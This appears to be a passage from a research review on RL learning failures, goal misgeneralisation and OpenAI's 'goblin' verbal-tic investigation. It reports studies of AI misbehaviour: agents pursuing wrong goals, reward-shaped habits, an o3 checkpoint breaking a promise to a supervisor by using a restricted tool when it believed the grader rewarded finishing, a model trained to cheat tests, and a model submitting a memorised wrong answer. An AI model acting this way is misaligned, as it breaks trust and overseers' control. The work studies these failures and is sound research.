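With $\lambda = 0.105$, the weight settles at 0.95, however long training continues. Suppose each state on the way to a goal has its own weight. Every state learns its value from the next one, so each step back towards the start shrinks the value by another 5%. A discount factor of 0.99 then acts like one of 0.94. Ten steps from the goal, a reward of 1 is worth 0.55 instead of 0.91, even though every part of the network has enough capacity.

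One of the paper's results supports this reading, since deleting random connections also reduces capacity but did not produce the same range of behaviours. Training a small network without weight decay would test this further. If lack of capacity is the cause, a healthy agent with three or four hidden units should also skip the optional goals and discount distant rewards more heavily.

Chalmers and colleagues reversed the effect by switching off the weight decay. The agent's reward dropped further at first, then slowly returned to its earlier level as the agent relearned the richer strategy. They also simulated four other accounts of depression: weaker prediction errors, stronger learning from punishment, heavier discounting and more exploration. None of these produced all the behaviours that weight decay did, but the researchers did not fit their model to data from patients.

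The weakened agents' behaviour is an induced trait, but it is also a learning failure, because the reward was unchanged and they earned less of it than they could have.

### An obsession-compulsion cycle that earns nothing

In *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways*, Sato, Shimomura and Morita (2023) produced a cycle of obsession and compulsion by changing how an agent learns, without the bonus for checking that Prasad's agents received.

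They used an existing model with two states, relief and obsession. In the relief state, the agent can either dwell on an intrusive thought, such as whether the door is locked, which takes it to the obsession state, or do something else and stay where it is. It receives a penalty of 1 each time it stays in the obsession state. Checking the door adds a penalty of 0.01 and returns the agent to relief with a probability of 50%, while doing something else adds no penalty but has only a 10% probability of returning it to relief. Checking is sensible once the agent is obsessed, because it ends the obsession after two steps on average instead of ten. The mistake is to dwell on the thought in the first place, since an agent that never does so has a return of 0, the best possible.

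Sato and colleagues' agent has two systems that estimate each action's value, and it averages their estimates. One system stores a separate value for each action, much like a Q-learning table. The other uses a *successor representation*, which describes an action by the actions that tend to follow it. If relief is better than expected, this second system also raises the value of the earlier actions that usually lead to relief.

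The agent learned to ignore the intrusive thought when it used either system alone, or when both systems learned equally from good and bad surprises. The cycle developed when the successor system learned mainly from good surprises and the separate values mainly from bad ones. In the main example, the learning rates were 0.09 for the favoured type of surprise and 0.01 for the other.

Credit for relief then spreads widely, even to the decision to dwell on the thought, because dwelling often precedes checking and relief. The penalty for being obsessed spreads much less. Dwelling can therefore end up with a positive value, though lower than that of doing something else. If the agent then keeps doing something else, it receives no reward, and the value of that action falls towards 0. Eventually dwelling has the higher value, and the cycle starts again.

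In the original model, the cycle ended on its own in long simulations, but it persisted when the researchers let old values slowly fade. It hardly developed when the agent had eight other things to do in the relief state. Making the agent choose its best-rated action almost every time also prevented the cycle within the 50,000 steps tested, because the agent then rarely dwelt on the thought. More randomness therefore helps sustain the repetition here, although it can stop a PPO agent from spinning.

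Sato and colleagues also looked for behaviour that would distinguish their account from rival ones. They used a two-stage task in which the first choice usually leads to one second stage and occasionally to another. People who understand this take into account whether an outcome followed a common or a rare transition. The researchers' agent did so more after a reward than after no reward, while agents based on the rival accounts did so about equally in both cases. Researchers could look for this difference in patients. However, the model does not explain patients' behaviour when the outcomes are punishments unless a similar system operates in another brain circuit.

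### Several models for the same patients

*Simulating Depression with Reinforcement Learning* (Dunsky, 2026), a bachelor thesis, started from an experiment in which 30 patients with depression and 26 healthy participants repeatedly chose between two symbols and saw either +1 or −1. The two symbols gave +1 with probabilities of 60% and 90% in the rich condition, and 10% and 40% in the poor condition. The patients learned less well in the poor condition than in the rich one, while the healthy group showed no significant difference between the two.

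The original researchers attributed this to a negativity bias, in which patients learn faster from −1 than from +1. Dunsky simulated that model and eight alternatives, using 1,000 agents per group. The alternatives changed how the agents learned, explored or perceived rewards, or gave them pessimistic starting values. Dunsky concludes that two of the eight alternatives reproduce the pattern.

One of these two models makes the same choices as the original, although its learning rate depends on whether the prediction error, rather than the reward, is positive or negative. All estimates start at 0 and stay between −1 and 1, so the error always has the same sign as the reward. If the estimate is 0.4, for example, a reward of +1 gives an error of +0.6 and a reward of −1 gives an error of −1.4. A reward of 0.2 would give an error of −0.2, and the two models would then differ. For this reason, Dunsky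 proposes tasks with graded or delayed rewards.

In the other alternative, the learning rate depends on regret, which is positive when the agent has chosen the symbol it currently rates lower. The mechanism is different, but the match is weak. By the final trials, healthy agents chose correctly about 80% of the time in the rich condition and 72% in the poor one. Dunsky had rejected a model with different levels of exploration partly because of a similar gap of about eight points. The thesis also states the learning rule in two opposite ways, once with depressed agents learning faster after regret and once without it.

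Dunsky judged the matches by eye, mostly against the original model's simulated curves. Those curves do not closely match the patients' results, which came closer together in the two conditions towards the end, while the simulated results did not. The thesis therefore gives a clear example of two descriptions that no choice in this task could distinguish, but only weak evidence that several different mechanisms fit the patients' results equally well.

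### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy. If the planner can be faulty in any way, any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner would turn that reward into that policy.

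For a spinning agent, at least four explanations fit:

| Supposed reward | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Pays for reaching the goal | Got stuck before it found the route |
| Pays for spinning | Always picks the action that pays most |
| Penalises spinning | Always picks the action that pays least |
| Pays nothing for any action | Spins whatever the reward is |

An observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation still couldn't tell which of the four explanations is correct, because all four predict the same actions.

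Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. The explanations in the last three rows need little more than a description of the policy itself, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account, with a sensible goal and a particular set of mistakes, is likely to be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations.

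People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can do this because they make assumptions about what others want and which mistakes others make, and these assumptions do not come from the observed behaviour. Similarly, the two-stage task of Sato and colleagues can distinguish between a few named mechanisms only because the researchers have already excluded all the others.

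Researchers who train an agent have evidence that someone who only observes its behaviour lacks. They wrote the reward, so they can calculate what spinning and walking earn under it. They can also inspect the network for dead units, rerun training from an earlier checkpoint, or change the entropy weight without changing the reward. Prasad's room with moving obstacles gives them a direct example of a better policy. With the same reward and settings, plain PPO sometimes reached the goal and was rewarded, while episodes that ran out of time earned nothing.

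## Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal in a new environment

Prasad's untreated agent got stuck in the room where it trained, but goal misgeneralisation appears only when an agent's surroundings change. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

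### The coin at the end of the level

The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many to solve by memorising a few sequences of moves. When the coin was then moved to a random place that the agent could reach, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

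During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same place, so agents earned the same reward whichever they learned. When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often, and moving it in more levels increased this further.

Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill separately from pursuit of the wrong goal. They judged that an agent lacked skill if it died or got stuck in levels like those used in training, and that it had the skill but the wrong goal if it reached the end of a level without collecting the moved coin. An agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even agents that had never encountered a moved coin in training missed it less often than that, so the coin must have influenced them somewhat.

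The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right". The critic had learned something different from the actor, since its value estimate was highest just before the wall and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. A critic's high value for a corner is therefore only weak evidence that the actor is trying to reach the corner.

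### Corners, colours and keys

In a maze version, the agent was a mouse that trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else in the test, the mouse still went to that corner. Someone who saw only the test would see the agent ignore its reward and go to the corner, although it had not learned to do this from a penalty.

Another maze tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent had never seen a gem or a red line, so the training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

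In the third environment, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

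### Agents and devices

By Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward in the new environment and behaviour that is still directed at some goal. To measure the second part, they used a method from Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two ways of predicting a recorded path $\tau$. An *agent* chooses moves that lead to a goal, while a *device* follows a table of fixed reactions. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

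$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In a grid with four possible moves, the likelihood of a path of $T$ steps for an agent with the goal $u$ is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid u) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{m_t}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps on which it made one of the best moves for that goal. If the move at step $t$ was among the best, $m_t$ is the number of equally good best moves. Otherwise, $m_t$ is the number of remaining moves. The fraction at the front comes from averaging over every possible error rate. Averaging the result over all candidate goals gives $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$.

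A device reacts to its *context*, which consists of its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Its likelihood is

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i n_{c,i}!}{(n_c+3)!}$$

where $n_{c,i}$ counts how often it made move $i$ in context $c$, and $n_c$ is the total for that context. If it made the same move all $n$ times, the factor is $6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]$, or 1/4 for one visit and 1/20 for three.

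Take a room of 7 × 7 open cells with the four corners as candidate goals. Suppose something circles a block of four cells in the middle for 12 steps. It meets four contexts three times each and always reacts in the same way, so the device likelihood is $(1/20)^4$, or 1 in 160,000. Whichever corner is the goal, two of the four moves lead towards it from every cell on the circle, and half of the steps are among them. The agent likelihood is

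$$\frac{1}{13\times 924}\times\frac{1}{2^{12}} \approx \frac{1}{49{,}200{,}000}$$

The device explanation is about 300 times as likely, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.3%. For 25 steps of circling, Orseau and colleagues found that this probability was below one in 200 million.

Suppose it starts in the bottom-left corner, facing right, and goes six cells right and six up, ending in the top-right corner. The first six steps each have two equally good moves, so the likelihood for the top-right corner is $1/13 \times 1/2^6$, or 1 in 832. Averaged over the four corners, this becomes about 1 in 3,328. A device needs three reactions: keep going right (six times), go up at the wall (once) and keep going up (five times). Its likelihood is $1/84 \times 1/4 \times 1/56$, or 1 in 18,816, so the probability that it is an agent is 85%.

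That probability depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 32% if all 49 cells are candidate goals instead of the four corners. It also falls when the agent repeats a route, because the formula assumes that an agent picks at random between equally short routes. Even with four candidates, it is 36% after three identical trips, so a trained network that always takes the same route starts to look like a device. After a single trip, the formula also gives an 85% probability of having a goal to a rule such as "go straight and turn left at a wall", which has none.

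### Four scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a 20 × 20 grid. They scripted paths to imitate different kinds of agent instead of recording the paths of trained agents. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
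| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison can be used to identify the path that imitates lost skill, but separating the wrong goal from the right one requires the reward, since both get 0.9999. Random moves are also an easy case. An agent that spins or follows a wall moves much more regularly, and none of the four paths resembles it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful candidate goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

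### A skill that brief training brings out

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the agent could still do the intended task in the new environment. This excludes agents that head purposefully for the wrong place but have also lost the ability to do the task. They count an agent as capable if it needs only brief further training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. They call this definition provisional, and it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

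The main example is an agent in a 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or acts at random here usually earns 0 or 1, so skilfully following the wrong partner lost the agent more reward than getting stuck.

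Another of their agents earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields that destroy monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An observer might call this anxiety that outlasts the danger. Agents trained with the same reward in episodes of 100 steps did not show this behaviour, because their training included time after the monsters were gone.

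One would apply the definition to an agent in a corner by training it briefly on the task's own reward in the new room, training a fresh network there for comparison, and counting how many training steps each needs before it reaches the goal reliably. Shah and colleagues give no cutoff for "brief". A failure to improve would not prove that the agent lacks the skill, because an agent whose policy has lost its randomness may never leave the corner to discover the reward. Their definition allows tuning on a small amount of data, so one could also train the agent to imitate a few recorded trips to the goal.

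### Scoring the substitute goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents pursued the suspected wrong goal. In one of their three grid worlds, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. They scored each agent on finding the cheese in ordinary mazes, on finding it in mazes where it was somewhere else, and on reaching the corner in those mazes. They never used the corner score in training.

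An agent with the wrong goal and one that has lost its skill in the unfamiliar mazes should both have a high first score and a low second score. The third score should be high for the agent with the wrong goal and low for the other. Agents that had seen few moved cheeses showed the pattern of a wrong goal. With standard training, this happened until about 10% of the training mazes had moved cheese. A world with keys and chests also needed about 10%, but one in which a dish usually marked the cheese needed only 1%, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

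Standard training maximises the average return, so an agent can still do badly in rare mazes. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese has been moved in 1% of mazes, an agent that never finds the moved cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. The researchers also tried methods based on *regret*, the best possible return in a maze minus the agent's return. If the moved cheese is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.999, the best return is 0.991, so an agent that waits in the corner has a regret of 0.991. In these methods, a second program looks for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them more often.

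Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the best return on any mix of mazes. When 1% of the training mazes had moved cheese, agents trained with any of their regret methods found it, while agents given standard training did not. The methods did less well when they estimated the best possible return from the highest return that any run had achieved. In the keys-and-chests environment, this estimate made one method do worse than standard training.

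### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly concerns language models, but some of its measures would also suit a grid-world agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. An agent with weak capabilities can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly. An agent that stays in a corner but can still steer and dodge in separate tests should score near 0 for the goal. If it can no longer do either, its capabilities allow little more than random performance, so its goal-directedness can hardly be measured.

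*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with capability tests, then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. It also probes the model's internal representations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates purpose on a scale starting at "purely reactive", with higher ratings for systems whose goals are more stable. The test also considers whether the system resists attempts to redirect it. By that standard, the mouse that ignored the cheese after it was moved would look purposeful.

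Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They discuss MacDermott and colleagues' definition, which counts behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming the agent is pursuing a goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. They also ask how precisely to state a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece or any food, and each goal would lead to different behaviour in another maze. This is a reason to test an agent in several changed environments, since each one rules out some of the possible goals.

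### What to move around an agent in a corner

Suppose an agent was trained with the goal always in the top-right corner, but now spends its time in a corner although the goal is elsewhere. Its low win rate, like RSv5's in GW-B, does not show whether it has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. The table compares these two explanations with two others, that the agent has a fixed habit of going straight and turning left at walls, or that its reward favours hiding from obstacles.

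| Test | Wrong goal | Lost skill | Fixed habit | Hiding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it to the training room | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches it from the usual start | Hides there too |
| Start it in different places | Short route to the top right | Gets stuck in various places | Follows the walls | Goes where few obstacles are in view |
| Remove the obstacles | Still goes to the top right | Probably still gets stuck | Still follows the walls | May go to the goal |
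| Score arrivals at the top right | High | Low | Depends on the time limit | Low, unless it hides there |
| Train it briefly on the task's own reward | Learns faster than a new network | Learns little faster | Learns little faster | Learns faster if it once had the skill |

Varying the starting position is especially useful for detecting a habit. From the centre of the 7 × 7 room, facing left, an agent following the habit goes left to the wall, down, along the bottom and up the right-hand side. It reaches the top-right corner after 18 steps, while the shortest route takes six. Scoring only whether the agent arrives would miss this difference, so the evaluation should also compare the length of its route with the shortest one.

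Starting the agent in the corner would show much less about its goal, because an agent that never moves would perfectly achieve the goal "stay in this corner". Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent only if the task is non-trivial, and reaching the same corner from many different places meets that requirement. The agent's behaviour after it arrives is also weak evidence, because its training episodes always ended there and it never learned what to do next.

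The arrival score works only if someone has guessed the substitute goal. The agent might be heading for the top right, for any corner or for a wall of a particular colour. If the guess is wrong, the agent scores low on both the true goal and the guessed one, and it appears to have lost its skill when it is pursuing a different goal. A room with an extra corner and differently coloured walls would distinguish between these three goals, much as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. It would not rule out a goal that nobody had thought of, and the identifiability problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described would remain.

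Tests based on movement also cannot distinguish a sufficiently detailed habit from a goal. If the habit is a table that lists the right move for every cell in the room, it produces the shortest route to the corner from every start, as an agent with that goal would. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, such a table counts as an agent, because the devices it includes can react only to their last move and the cell in front. A new layout of walls could reveal the difference, because the stored moves would run into obstacles, but an agent that has the goal could also run into them if it cannot find its way in an unfamiliar room.

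## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded habit in a language model

Changing the walls of a room can help show whether a grid-world agent has a goal or only a habit. The nearest equivalent for a language model is changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. OpenAI compared behaviour under different system prompts when it investigated why the models behind ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

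OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for playful writing. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

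These percentages do not show how common the words were. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 mentions in 100,000 answers to 11. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for, and warn that raw frequency cannot establish one. For example, the word "goblin" is not a tic in an answer about folklore, where it is relevant. OpenAI later found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate, but that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics like "goblin".

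### From a personality to a reward

The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and use language playfully. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

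OpenAI took this clustering as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But the clustering alone does not show that training caused the habit, because the prompt encouraged whimsy and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games.

During reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a task, graders score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI next used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

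OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 of them favouring the creatures. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for topic but not for style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. One could test this by replacing each goblin with an equally lively image that has no creature in it and scoring the answers again. If the scores stayed the same, the grader was rewarding playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. Training would have encouraged goblins in either case, but if the grader was rewarding playfulness, filtering out creature words might still allow another tic to develop.

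### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The bonus need not have been large. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard solution for training that maximises reward while penalising changes to the original model:

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose answers with goblins score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar answers, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Their odds then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so if goblins used to appear in one answer in 1,000, they now appear in about one in 136.

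Goblins also appeared outside Nerdy, even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. A single network produces the answers to every prompt, so an update meant for one prompt can change the answers to the others. This spread is not optimal under the same formula. The bonus is zero for any other prompt, so the best policy would mention goblins there as rarely as before.

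OpenAI tested for this by tracking goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, so the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy personality and still be much more common there. For example, if mentions went from 1% of answers to 3% with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is an inference from the measured rise in both rates, since a second cause acting on all prompts at once could also have tripled them. Transfer is still the likelier explanation, because OpenAI found a reward that favoured the words and has not reported another cause.

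The habit could also spread through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because developers reuse some of a model's own output as examples. An answer that mentions goblins and scored highly for playfulness can become an example, and the next model then learns to mention goblins by imitation, without any reward for it. That model mentions goblins more often, and its answers can end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it has not measured how much they contributed to the habit.

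Bhalla and colleagues showed that training data can be enough to cause such a habit. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to mention goblins. In a second stage, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they replaced the pairs for another 5% of prompts so that only the preferred answer mentioned goblins. The model then discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to one set of test prompts. Subtracting a goblin score from the reward in the second stage greatly reduced the habit, as did three other interventions. Because the researchers added the goblins deliberately, the experiment demonstrates a possible mechanism but cannot show that it operated at OpenAI.

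### More goblins after the personality was gone

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. If Nerdy's users then received ordinary answers, the personality's share of the mentions implies a drop of about 66%. Retiring Nerdy removed a prompt but did not change the trained network.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 having started training before anyone found the cause. The case differs from Prasad's grid worlds, where the avoidance persisted after Prasad had removed the penalty from training. GPT-5.5's training data still contained the recycled text mentioning goblins, and OpenAI does not specify whether the Nerdy reward was also still in use.

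OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and has filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). This instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

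### What outsiders could check

The habit itself has some outside confirmation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, reports that the model-comparison site Arena posted a plot showing a rise in creature words across GPT models in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them.

The post's own tests produced few mentions of goblins. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, five GPT models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 replies. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The post presented these results as evidence against an artefact of training. A later update added a concession and a link to OpenAI's report.

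The tests were poorly suited to detecting this habit. OpenAI had found goblins in metaphors, and a request for a single word leaves no room for a metaphor. The samples were also small. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, there is about a 60% chance that 50 answers contain none.

No outside group is known to have checked the cause, which would require access to OpenAI's rewards and training data.

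### Why poor learning is an unlikely explanation

Under the Nerdy prompt, answers with goblins mostly scored higher than other answers to the same tasks, so the return comparison counts against a learning failure. OpenAI also contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training measure. A network that had lost its ability to learn would probably do worse at many things, and there is no obvious reason why it would mention trolls and pigeons more often.

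The goblin metaphors look like an induced trait under the Nerdy prompt. In the rest of ChatGPT, they are closer to a generalisation failure, because the model carried a rewarded style into settings where that reward did not apply. Goal misgeneralisation would be too strong a term, since the model still answered the question and a stray metaphor is not really a goal.

Proving the cause would take a training experiment. OpenAI could start from a checkpoint that precedes the rise and train four groups of copies, with several seeds in each. One group would get the Nerdy reward, one the recycled goblin answers, one both and one neither. OpenAI would then count creature metaphors with and without the Nerdy prompt. If creature metaphors without the prompt rose in the group that had only the reward, the habit would have transferred through the network itself. If they rose only in the groups trained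 on the recycled answers, imitation would be responsible. A rise in all four groups would point to a cause that OpenAI has not found.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so its repair cannot replace this experiment. A later model without the goblin habit would not show which change had worked.

Part of the question can be studied in smaller models with little compute. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learns a goblin habit under some system prompts and is then tested under others, including an empty prompt and the Codex instruction. This design can measure how far a habit spreads beyond its original prompt, but it can't show what caused the goblin habit at OpenAI.

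### Does the model want the reward?

A model might mention goblins out of habit, or because it expects a grader to reward them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built a test for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing either.

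The test changes those beliefs and measures whether the behaviour follows. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers according to which graders reward one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. A second copy reads the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If $f$ is the first style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the users prefer it}$$

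If a copy uses the style in 90% of its programs when graders like it and in 20% when users like it, the gap is 70 percentage points.

The researchers included an opposing party because of a problem in early trials. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that reads only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The researchers put the claims into training documents because a model that finds them in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

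They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

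The method also gave plausible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. That version's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues did not test creature words, but their design could be used to do so. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward creature metaphors and users dislike them, and the other would learn the opposite. Exposure to so much text about goblins might increase mentions in both copies, so the test should measure the difference between them. Because the word is rare, that difference should be expressed in log-odds, which the researchers use for their coding results. On that scale, a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is about as large as one from 25% to 50%.

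A large gap would mean that the model mentions goblins partly to please graders. A gap near zero would suggest a habit that doesn't depend on what graders like, but only if the model had absorbed the documents and recalled them during the task. The models in the study did not always do so. Neither result would show where the behaviour came from, since the Nerdy reward could have produced either kind. The result would also apply only to the kind of conversation tested.

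The existing evidence leans towards habit rather than reward-seeking. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can cheat through a narrow learned rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. Goblins also appeared in answers that the Nerdy reward never scored, which fits such a rule. This is weak evidence, because a reward-seeking model might also mention goblins there if it wrongly believed its graders liked them.

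### 24 or 48?

A rewarded response can also conflict with the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, calls one such pattern "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation $-\tfrac12 S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$, but wrote 48. It corrected itself but kept returning to 48, attributed the error to a demon, and finally submitted 48.

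The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so answering 48 had earned the higher reward. Anthropic often saw the pattern on problems whose answers in the training data were wrong. Its researchers traced the answer back through the network to a feature they labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was reading the question. This suggests that the model had memorised the answer, rather than miscalculated or made a new guess about what the grader would reward. OpenAI has not published this kind of evidence for the goblins.

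Anthropic describes the model's reasoning in these episodes as distressed. An internal feature that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during the episodes, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic did not see the behaviour in ordinary pilot use. Training a copy of the model with the label corrected to 24 would test whether the wrong reward was the cause.
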